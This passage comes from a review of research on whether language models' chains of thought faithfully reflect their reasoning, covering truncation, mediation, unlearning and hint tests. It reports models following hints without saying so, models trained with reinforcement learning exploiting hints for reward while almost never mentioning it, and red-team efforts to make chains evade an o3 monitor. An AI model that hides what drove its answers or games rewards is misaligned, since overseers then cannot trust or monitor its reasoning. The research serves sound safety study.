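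$$\mathrm{AOC}=1-\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{c_0+c_1}{2}+\frac{c_1+c_2}{2}+\dots+\frac{c_{n-1}+c_n}{2}\right)$$

For the first model, the values of *c* are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The terms in the bracket are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the area under the curve is 1.5/4 = 0.375 and the AOC is 0.625.

A higher score means that the answer depends on more of the chain. The score stays below 1 even when the answer depends on the whole chain, because the full chain's answer always matches itself. By this formula, a four-sentence chain can score at most 0.875. Matches by chance lower the score further, so a model that guessed at random among five options until it saw the last sentence of that chain would average 0.70.

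### Large differences between tasks

The table gives the scores from Lanham and colleagues, with the model's accuracy when it answered with and without a chain.

| Task | AOC, chain cut short | AOC, mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
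| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the answer on more than 60% of AQuA questions, but on fewer than 10% in each of the last three sets. The gain in accuracy from the chain was a poor predictor of how much the model relied on it. On LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet the task had the second-highest reliance score. The chain must have changed many answers there, about as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

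A model's accuracy without the chain predicts the scores much better. The scores fall almost steadily as this accuracy rises, and Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its chain when it can't do the task without one.

They then compared models of different sizes by how often each gave the same answer with and without a chain, a measure that takes less computation. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one. On six, it changed its answer more often than models of any other size, because the smallest models could not yet use a chain. Similarly, on sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, the chain mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. They concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

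### Why a capable model looks unfaithful

That conclusion holds only if the measure tracks faithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison on three families of open models. Larger Llama 2 models did change their answers less often. But the turning point came at about 1 billion parameters in one family and below 7 billion in Llama 2, so it was not always at 13 billion.

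They also found a flaw in the measure. Some weak models prefer a certain letter whatever the question is. A model that always picks (A) gives the same answer with and without a chain every time, so it scores as completely unfaithful, although its chains have nothing to do with it. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, asked again without a chain, and counted how often the model picked the same letter. They then divided:

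$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{share of answers that are the same with and without a chain}}{\text{share of letters that are the same after shuffling}}$$

The model that always picks (A) now scores 1/1 = 1. A model that answers every four-option question correctly also gives the same answer with or without a chain. But when the options are shuffled, it picks the same letter only a quarter of the time, so it scores 1/0.25 = 4.

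After this correction, small models no longer looked unusually unfaithful. The score closely followed accuracy, which explained 74% of its variation, up from 2.5% before.

A simple case shows why the same-answer rate should be linked to accuracy. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses evenly on the other 40, and its chains never affect its answers. On average, it gets 60 + 10 = 70 questions right. Its answers with and without a chain also agree on 60 + 10 = 70, because two independent guesses agree a quarter of the time. The same-answer rate then equals its accuracy, although a preference for certain letters hides this. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model must have less faithful chains, and advise against using the rate to measure faithfulness.

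A more serious problem is that removing a chain tests only whether the model can answer without it, not whether the model used the chain when it was there. In the apple problem, a capable model can work out 23 − 20 + 6 without writing anything, so it still answers 9 when the chain is gone. But it may have read the 9 from the last step when the chain was there. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models hold the information from the steps in their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can use it without writing it out.

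### Separating the route through the chain from the route around it

Planting a mistake in the chain is more informative than removing the chain, because the chain then disagrees with what the model would have concluded alone. Causal mediation analysis extends this idea by estimating how much the question influences the answer through the chain and how much directly, since the model can still read the question when it answers. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) estimated both influences by pairing a question with a chain written for a different question.

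One of their questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. According to its chain, Poseidon is a Greek god of the sea and Vulcan is a Roman god of fire. The altered question replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and according to its chain, both are gods of the sea.

| Question | Chain | What the model should answer if it follows the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | Vulcan | no |
| Vulcan | Neptune | yes |
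| Neptune | Vulcan | no |

The *indirect effect* is the drop in accuracy on the original question from the first row to the second, where only the chain changes. The *direct effect* is the drop from the first row to the third, where only the question changes. A model that bases its answer entirely on its chain should have a large indirect effect and no direct effect.

On GSM8K word problems, ChatGPT came close, with an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0. GPT-4, a stronger model, had 21.0 and 30.0. But Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 often recognised the altered steps as wrong and corrected them. Its low indirect effect was partly a result of this checking, which does not seem like a fault. On StrategyQA, which includes the question about Poseidon, GPT-4 had the larger indirect effect, at 40.0 compared with 15.3 for ChatGPT.

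The effects also seemed to depend on training. With chains that GPT-4 wrote for GSM8K, the base version of Llama-2-7B had an indirect effect of 27.5 points and a direct effect of 8.5. The chat version, whose training included human feedback, had an indirect effect of 1.4 and a direct effect of 36.7. Paul and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may make models less likely to follow their chains.

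Because these effects are differences in accuracy, they miss some changes. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions right and an altered chain changes all 100 answers, the indirect effect can't exceed 30 points. A switch from one wrong answer to another doesn't change it. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the share of answers that change, whether or not they were right. It applies this measure and two of the older tests to three models. These are the results on ARC-Easy, before any additional training.

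| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.2% | 96.4% | 85.6% |
| AOC, chain cut short | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.101 |
| Answers changed by dots in place of the chain | 4.2% | 54.2% | 55.8% |
| Answers changed by an altered chain (indirect) | 96.2% | 88.6% | 79.8% |
| Answers changed by an altered question (direct) | 35.8% | 40.4% | 42.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks almost completely unfaithful when its chain is cut short, and almost completely faithful when the chain is replaced with one that supports a different answer. Both results can be right, because the model can answer most of the questions without the chain but changes its answer when given a chain that supports another. A paper that reported only one of these tests could call the same model faithful or unfaithful, depending on which test it used.

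The dots also changed more than half of Qwen3-8B's answers, although cutting the chain short changed few. A likely reason is that the model handles a long row of dots poorly because such text is unfamiliar. Lanham and colleagues suspected the same cause when accuracy fell slightly on some of their tasks.

Wang, Yao and colleagues also tried to make models rely on their chains. They trained each model to give the answer its chain supported, even when the chain was deliberately wrong or the question was misleading or missing. Then they blocked the model from attending to the question while it wrote its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, the direct effect fell from 35.8% to 0.2%, and the share of answers that changed when dots replaced the chain rose from 4.2% to 63.6%. Accuracy rose slightly, to 94.4%.

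Part of this improvement comes from the test itself. When the question is blocked and dots replace the chain, the model has little besides the answer options to use, so its answer is likely to change. Blocking the question without any training raised the figure to 61.0%. Wang, Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that the block doesn't limit the model to the written words, because its internal activity while it writes the chain can carry information about the question that the text doesn't contain.

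Their true-or-false questions show why it is legitimate for the question to have some direct influence on the answer. When they blocked the whole question, the model could no longer see which claim it had to judge, so they left a fifth of the question visible. A model that reads the question to apply its chain correctly isn't necessarily bypassing the chain.

### Unlearning a step

Editing the chain's text doesn't change what the model knows, so the model can restore whatever the edit removed. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) edited the model's weights instead, using a method called FUR.

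The model writes a chain, which the researchers split into sentences. For each sentence, they make a copy of the model and train it to make that sentence less likely. This training changes only one part of each layer, where earlier research found that models store facts, and targets content words so that the copy can still write explanations. Each copy then answers the question without writing a chain. If the answer changes for at least one copy, the chain counts as faithful.

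Suppose a model answers that Poseidon and Neptune are similar, and its chain includes the sentence that Neptune is a god of the sea. If the model changes its answer after unlearning that fact, it was probably using the fact, even when it answered without a chain. FUR can therefore find faithful chains that a truncation test would classify as post-hoc. Tutek and colleagues tested FUR only on questions where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain.

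Across four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, FUR counted 22% to 71% of chains as faithful. It counted more chains as faithful than a planted-mistake test did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, for example, FUR counted 40% of chains as faithful, while the planted-mistake test counted 16%.

Tutek and colleagues call their rate a lower bound on faithfulness, because an unchanged answer has several possible explanations: the unlearning may have failed to remove the fact, the model may have had another valid route to the same answer, or the chain may have been unfaithful. Only the last should count against the model, but the test can't distinguish it from the other two.

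The rate is a lower bound only if the answers changed because the model lost the content of that step. Retraining can also disturb a model in other ways. Tutek and colleagues checked for this by asking each altered copy 20 other questions from the same set, and found that 95% to 99.5% of the answers stayed the same. That sounds safe, but FUR gives each chain several chances to pass. If unlearning any one sentence disturbs 5.2% of answers, the worst rate in their checks, then a five-sentence chain would pass by accident

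$$1-0.948^5\approx 23\%$$

of the time, assuming that the disturbances are independent. For ten sentences the figure would be 41%. In the combination with that 5.2% rate, FUR counted 45% of chains as faithful. At the best rate, 0.5%, a five-sentence chain would pass by accident only 2.5% of the time.

Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) tested whether side effects of unlearning contribute to faithfulness scores in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. They had models unlearn irrelevant knowledge or text with its words shuffled, neither of which should affect an answer that depends on the real steps. Both still produced substantial faithfulness scores. The same side effects helped explain why scores varied so much with model size and chain length. A FUR score therefore needs to be compared with a control. Without one, the score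 may be too high as well as too low.

Tutek and colleagues also found that answers changed more often when unlearning was more effective (a correlation of 0.935), and took this as a sign that the chains were generally faithful. But stronger retraining should also cause more side effects, so the same correlation could appear if many of the changes were accidental. Their better evidence is that the changes at least spread to the reasoning that the models wrote after unlearning. Where the answer had changed, a language model classified between 67% and 94% of the new chains as supporting a different answer from the old ones, depending on the model and question set.

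### How reasoning models respond to edited chains

The chains in most of these studies are a few sentences long, but reasoning models write much longer ones and often correct themselves. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of nine open reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Some edits were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model or a paraphrase of everything so far. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a wrong step, an invented fact or the start of a chain about something else. The model then continued its own chain eight times from each edit, and passed if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

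The models nearly always recovered from edits to their reasoning. Edits near the beginning did more harm than later ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. The two strongest models still answered more than 99% of questions correctly after up to five wrong steps, separated by some of the models' own reasoning. The test included only questions that all the models had originally answered correctly, so recovery may be less reliable on harder ones.

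On a planted-mistake test, all these unchanged answers would count as evidence of post-hoc reasoning, but the models often corrected the mistake in the chain itself. After an invented rule about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the correct equation. Its answer stayed the same because of this correction, so the chain was still part of the computation. Telling whether a model ignored a mistake or corrected it requires reading what it wrote after the edit.

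Paraphrasing lowered accuracy in mathematics more consistently than any other edit. In ordinary chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the reasoning so far. The paraphrases removed much of this doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in under 8% of the sentences that followed. Seven of the nine models also wrote chains that were 22% to 62% shorter.

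This makes the original paraphrase test harder to interpret. Lanham and colleagues reasoned that if wording carried hidden information, a paraphrase would lower accuracy. Accuracy did fall when von Recum and colleagues paraphrased chains, but probably because the chains lost words like "wait", which prompt a model to check its work, rather than hidden information. When they added "Wait" after each edit on logic questions, the pass rate for edits that put an unrelated chain near the beginning rose by 20.5 points on average. The gain was much smaller for most other edits, many of which the models already handled well.

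When recovering from an inserted paragraph of irrelevant Wikipedia text, every model wrote a longer chain, from 53% longer to more than seven times the original length. A test that records only whether the answer changed would miss this effect.

### Dependence that the steps don't justify

The tests so far measure only how the answer depends on the chain, but each step can also depend on earlier steps, including ones that have no logical bearing on it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* measures both kinds of dependence. A strong language model first lists which earlier steps each step needs. The method then hides some earlier steps and measures how much the tested model's predictions change.

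Suppose the apple chain contains an unnecessary step:

1. 23 − 20 = 3
2. 3 is about 13% of 23
3. 3 + 6 = 9

Step 3 needs step 1 but not step 2. If hiding step 2 changes how likely the model is to write step 3, then the model depends on something that its stated reasoning doesn't justify. The paper calls the share of such dependence *unfaithfulness*. Step 2 is also a detour, because no step leading to the answer uses it. The paper calls the share of dependence that goes into writing detours *inefficiency*.

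| What the model is writing | Dependence on steps it needs | Dependence on other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 (detour) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Answer | 0.5 | 0 |

These invented amounts total 2.0, so unfaithfulness is 0.1/2.0 = 5% and inefficiency is 0.5/2.0 = 25%. The detour counts as faithful because the model used step 1 to write it.

For Qwen3-30B, unfaithfulness averaged 18% on MATH and 26% on questions that combine several facts, while inefficiency averaged 36% and 55%. The measures responded to deliberate changes in the prompt. An instruction to avoid unnecessary reasoning halved inefficiency on MATH. When the researchers gave the model an answer and told it to conceal this, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%. Neither measure was consistently related to whether the answer was correct, so answer accuracy can't be used in their place.

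Removing all the detours and asking for the answer again changed accuracy by no more than half a point in eight of ten combinations of model and question set. The detours were therefore unnecessary once the rest of the chain existed, though they may still have helped the model produce it.

Both scores are shares of the answer's total dependence on the chain, which limits their use for post-hoc reasoning. If a model recalls its answer from the question alone, the answer hardly depends on the chain, and a low unfaithfulness score describes only how that small dependence is divided. Anyone using the measure should report the total dependence as well.

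### When the chain has to carry the computation

Most of these difficulties arise because the model could have answered without the chain. The results are easier to interpret when it couldn't. If a model fails at a problem when it answers immediately but succeeds after writing a chain, writing the chain must have helped.

The difference in accuracy with and without a chain gives a minimum for how often the chain changes the answer. On AQuA, accuracy rose from 28% without a chain to 43% with one, so the chain must have changed the answer on at least 15% of the questions. On ARC-Easy, accuracy was 96% either way, so the minimum is zero. The true share can be much higher, and on AQuA it was 60%.

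A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, which is another reason to expect hard problems to need a chain. If a calculation is too long for one pass through the layers, the model has to work through it in the text, or at least in its internal activity at earlier tokens.

The more a model can compute without a chain, the less it has to write in one. Suppose a model must add 16 numbers and can add only four at once without writing anything. Each addition replaces four numbers with one total, leaving three fewer, so getting from 16 numbers to one takes five additions. The last gives the answer, so the model has to write down at least the other four totals. If it can add eight numbers at once, it needs to write down only two. If it can add all 16, it needs no chain, and any totals it writes may not affect its answer. This is consistent with the results on sums in Lanham and colleagues, where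 the chain mattered less for larger models and easier sums.

This *necessity argument* matters for safety because if a harmful plan is too complicated for a model to work out silently, the model has to do some of the planning in the chain, where a monitor might catch it. A simple harmful choice may not need a chain. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends monitoring chains for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but describes this monitoring as imperfect and possibly fragile.

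Even when a model needs its chain to do a calculation, the chain can leave out why the model chose its method. In the addition example, the four totals must exist somewhere, but the model doesn't have to explain why it grouped the numbers as it did. The totals could also be in a form that people can't read, or in the model's internal activity instead of the words. The tests with dots and paraphrases found no sign of either in one model in 2023, but researchers need to repeat them on each new generation of models and measure how much those models can do without a chain.

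## Changing the question to see whether the chain reports what moved the answer

In perturbation tests, researchers change the chain and see how the answer changes. They can also change the question. If the answer changes, they know the edit influenced it and can check whether the chain mentions that influence, even though nobody can list everything that produced the answer.

### The hint test, step by step

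Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) popularized this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased models with features such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the correct option. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), reordering the options changed up to 36% of answers, and the chains gave reasons for whatever the model had picked without mentioning the order.

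A hint test now usually has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the questions where the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count the share of those chains that acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question, then switches to B when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the reasoning chain for B includes only chemical reasons, it counts as unfaithful because it leaves out what seems to have changed the answer.

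Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran this test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their six kinds of hint included a person's opinion, metadata containing the answer, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the models probably didn't omit it for lack of space. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often to earn reward, but their chains mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

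### Answers that would have moved anyway

The third step assumes that the hint caused the change, but models also change their answers by chance. To check how often this happens, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice without hints on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). Of the 52 questions the model got wrong at first, it got 16 right on the second run. If the second prompt had contained a hint to the right answer, a tester would have attributed those changes to the hint and counted any chain that didn't mention it as unfaithful, even though the hint had no effect.

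Chen and colleagues correct for this by dividing the raw rate by α, an estimate of the share of switches that the hint really caused. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, give the formula as

$$\text{corrected rate}=\min\left(\frac{\text{raw rate}}{\alpha},\ 1\right)$$

We can estimate α from the answers that moved somewhere else. Let *p* be the share of answers that move to the hinted option, *q* the share that move to any other option, and *n* the number of options. If chance changes are equally likely to land on each option, then each of the *n* − 2 options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one receives *q*/(*n* − 2). The hinted option should receive the same amount by chance, so

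$$\alpha=1-\frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. When a hint is added, 200 answers move to the hinted option and 80 move to the other two options, an average of 40 each. This suggests that about 40 of the 200 would have moved to the hinted option anyway, so α, the estimated share of those moves caused by the hint, is 160/200 = 0.8. If 60 of the 200 chains acknowledge the hint, the raw rate is 60/200 = 30% and the corrected rate is 60/160 = 37.5%.

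METR points out that the equal-chance assumption can fail. A model that has ruled out two options and is choosing between the other two will switch almost entirely between those two. If one of them is the hinted option, very few chance changes go to any other option, so α stays close to 1 and the correction has almost no effect. This is most likely when the hint points to the correct answer, because a model's second guess is often the correct one.

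A better design makes lucky matches rare. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model has already answered correctly, then adds a hint that suggests a wrong answer. The model is very unlikely to produce that particular wrong answer by accident.

Newer models still score low, at least the small ones. Luo and colleagues measured a corrected rate of 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.0% for Gemma-4-12B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions.

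### Which chains go in the denominator

Some studies leave out the third step and count acknowledgments among all the hinted responses, including those where the model didn't take the hint. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to compare the alternatives. Its hints all pointed to wrong answers on GPQA. The last two rows of the table are calculated from its figures.

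| | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the hint (share of all hinted responses) | 63% | 41% | 71% |
| Chain mentions the hint (share of all hinted responses) | 52% | 47% | 47% |
| Chain mentions the hint (share of matching answers) | 61% | 54% | 52% |
| Answer matches, no mention (share of all hinted responses) | 25% | 19% | 34% |

Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B tie in the second row and are almost level in the third. But in the fourth row, Gemma-3 12B follows hints without mentioning them nearly twice as often as Qwen-3.5 9B, because it follows hints more often overall.

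The second row is the hardest to interpret because it gives credit to chains that mention a hint only to reject it. The third row is the usual hint-test rate, which measures how likely a reader is to find out about an influence that was there. The fourth is more useful for estimating how often hidden influence occurs. Nguyen and colleagues did not filter on the model's answer without the hint, so no row excludes questions where the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. They argue that such cases are rare, since the hinted option accounted for 76% to 87% of all errors.

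### What counts as an acknowledgment

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested how much the result depends on the detector, the method used to judge whether a chain acknowledges the hint. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with five kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and three detectors graded the chains from those cases.

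One detector searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same patterns, then put the chains that matched none of them to a vote by three language models. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The table shows the share of chains that each detector counted as faithful, for five of the models and overall.

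| | Text patterns | Patterns, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models with the panel and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B goes from ninth to third. The overall figure for text patterns, 74.4%, is less certain than the other two, because Young's breakdown of the rates by kind of hint implies about 82%.

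The panel method's rate and Claude's differed most for hints about someone's opinion. The panel method counted 97.3% of those chains as faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. Only the panel method accepted the chain in 883 cases, and only Claude did in two. A typical disputed chain contains the professor's suggestion of B, followed by a claim that a careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. A pattern search accepts this chain because it mentions the professor. Claude rejects it because it presents the analysis as the reason for choosing B.

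Claude's verdict seems closer to the definition of faithfulness here. The model gave a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion, so a chain that presents B as an independent conclusion is probably misleading, even though it mentions the professor. But Claude could also be too generous. When a chain said D fitted "the expected format", Claude counted that as acknowledging the metadata that contained the answer. Young had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which detector is the most accurate.

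The 39% that Chen and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-R1 therefore can't be compared directly with Young's 74.8% or 94.8%. The prompts and the version of the model also differed, so the detector may explain only part of the gap.

Other studies have used very loose or very strict detectors. The pattern list in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) includes "notice", "observe" and "note that", which appear in many chains that have nothing to do with a hint. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a judge instructed to count a chain as silent whenever the judge is uncertain.

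The measured acknowledgment rate also depends on which text is searched. In *Lie to Me*, Young searched both the chains and the replies to the user for keywords. About 87.5% of the chains acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment in their replies, though some of the gap may exist simply because a short reply leaves out most of what was in the chain. Either way, someone who sees only the reply will usually not learn about the hint.

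### When using the hint takes work

METR's main objection to these tests is that the hints are too easy. A model can understand "the answer is (A)" without writing anything, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in the chain. By the necessity argument, if a hint takes work to understand, the model should have to do some of that work in the chain.

METR wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. In one of the harder ones, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser by email. In the brainteaser, a donkey eats 3 inches from a piece of pasta and 8 inches remain, so the piece was 11 inches long. The second email mentions that adding 4 gives "the target answer", which is therefore 15. To measure difficulty, METR asked each model to decode the hint without a chain, and counted the hint as requiring one if the model gave the right answer no more than 1% of the time.

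The problems came from DAFT Math, which METR assembled from 199 hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers. METR kept only the problems that a model failed in all ten attempts without a hint. Guessing a whole number is much harder than guessing one of four letters, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

METR then used two definitions of faithfulness. Under the strict one, the chain must acknowledge the hint. Under the relaxed one, a chain is also faithful if it shows every major step of decoding the hint. Suppose the hint is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, and adds 7 to reach 23. This chain fails the strict definition because it is false about where the numbers came from, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation. If the model instead attributes 23 to divine inspiration, the chain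 fails both.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B were not reliably faithful in the strict sense, even with hard hints, but they were almost always faithful in the relaxed sense. METR found three possible failures among 21,272 responses to hints that required a chain, and in those cases the model may have solved the problem itself.

METR also tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a hint at all. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the hint. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that used a hint and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even with the easiest hints, it identified about 99% of the responses that used one.

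These rates are less impressive if misuse is rare. If 100 of 10,000 responses used a forbidden hint, only about one in five of o3's flags would be right. The responses with hints were also to problems the models couldn't solve, while the others were to easier problems, and o3 may have used that difference to tell them apart.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time, so METR also wrote a prompt that pushed models to use them. This prompt may have made the models more likely to acknowledge the hints in their chains. METR and Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, then spent 119 hours on prompts meant to produce misleading chains. These prompts lowered faithfulness on easy hints but not on hard ones, and none produced chains that escaped detection by o3.

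METR accepts that simple influences can stay hidden, such as when a model takes a protected characteristic into account while reviewing a CV, or answers a question the way the user would like. The original hint tests measured similar influences, so METR's results limit how far the low rates from those tests generalise but do not overturn them.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes a chain unfaithful

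Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the definition itself. They argue that every chain has to leave things out, so a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete but still accurate in what it includes.

In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains behind switched answers left out the hint, which matches the usual result. They then ran two of the tests from the previous section on those chains. Replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed more than 20% of answers in many settings, and up to 60% in one. Of the Llama-3.2-3B chains that the unlearning test could evaluate, it counted at least half as faithful. This is weak evidence, because the side effects of unlearning can inflate the test's scores, but the ellipsis result suggests that many of these chains did affect the answer.

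To test whether models could have mentioned the hint, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each question. Let *n* be the number of samples whose answer moved to the hinted option, and *c* the number of those whose chains mention the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* such chains mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the questions. If 40 samples moved to the hinted option and four of their chains mention the hint, then faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 88%.

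With a professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 90% at *k* = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. The rate hardly rose for any of the three models when the hint was metadata or black squares marking the correct options. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness to the professor hint is incompleteness. They argue that if models were faithful only at random, the rate should grow similarly for all three kinds of hint.

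This argument is weaker than it looks, because the growth depends heavily on the starting rate. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains have an 89% chance of including at least one mention. If each has a 0.1% chance, 16 chains have a less than 2% chance. Random mentions can therefore produce either a steep curve or a flat one, depending on their rate. In practice, a monitor also usually reads only the chain behind the model's answer, not the best of 16.

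Their mediation results are more convincing. They took a chain that the model had written after seeing a professor hint, but that never mentioned the hint, and attached it to the original question without the hint. The chain alone made the hinted answer more likely in every combination of small model and question set, so at least part of the hint's influence went through what the model wrote. With metadata hints, more of the influence went directly from the prompt to the answer.

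A chain can help produce an answer and still mislead readers about why the model gave it. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided case for B, that case helps produce the answer B, but a reader will think the model chose B because of the chemistry. Luo and colleagues call an explanation *incomplete* if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites something that didn't. ("Unsound" here doesn't mean that the chain's steps are incorrect.) Hint tests detect incompleteness, but they can't show that the rest of the chain is false or that the model didn't use it.

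The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the original claim, that models often follow simple hints without mentioning them, so a chain that contains no sign of an influence is weak evidence that there was none. The labels for individual chains may also be wrong. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the chains it labeled as mentioning the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the chains that did. They repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on chains that contained no words from the hint and found the same results.

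### Preferences that arrive through tools

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but a model working as an agent can also be influenced by emails, notes and documents it reads through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared these two sources in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using a test they call FACE-Eval.

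The questions, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, have no single correct answer. Each of the 5,000 prompts contains a cue about what the user prefers, for example that they are liberal or conservative, or an expert or a novice. An *explicit* cue summarises the preference. An *implicit* cue is raw material, such as Slack messages or browsing history, from which the model has to infer the preference. The same text appears either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. Another 100 prompts have no cue.

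Gema and colleagues report three rates:

- cue-following rate = answers that follow the cue / all cued responses
- verbalised commitment rate = chains that state a decision to follow the cue / answers that follow it
- unverbalised adoption rate = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalised commitment rate)

The second test is stricter than an ordinary hint test because the chain must include something like a decision to lean towards the preference, not just mention it. A response counts only if its answer takes a stance and the same model took no firm position on the same scenario without a cue.

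The experiment covered 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. For every model, the decision appeared in the chain less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when the cue was implicit than when it was explicit. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B.

OLMo rarely followed cues from tools, so despite its large gap, there was little influence for its chains to omit. The third rate, unverbalised adoption, takes this into account. It was higher for tool cues on all 15 models, by 3 points for Gemma 4-E4B and up to 21 points for Qwen 3.5-27B.

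Each preference has only two sides, so a model that takes a side for other reasons will often match the cue by accident, which is less of a problem in hint tests with many possible answers. Excluding scenarios where the model already had a firm position reduces these matches but doesn't eliminate them, and the rates include no correction like α. Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the cue, depending on its form and where it appeared. The rate was lowest for implicit cues from tools, where chains also reported following the cue least often. If those cues had less effect, more of the matches would be accidental, and in those cases a faithful chain would have no influence to report. This could explain part of the gap, though probably not a difference as large as OLMo's.

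The published figures use Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the judge, the rate of verbalised commitment was higher for every model and some models ranked differently, but the main pattern of gaps remained.

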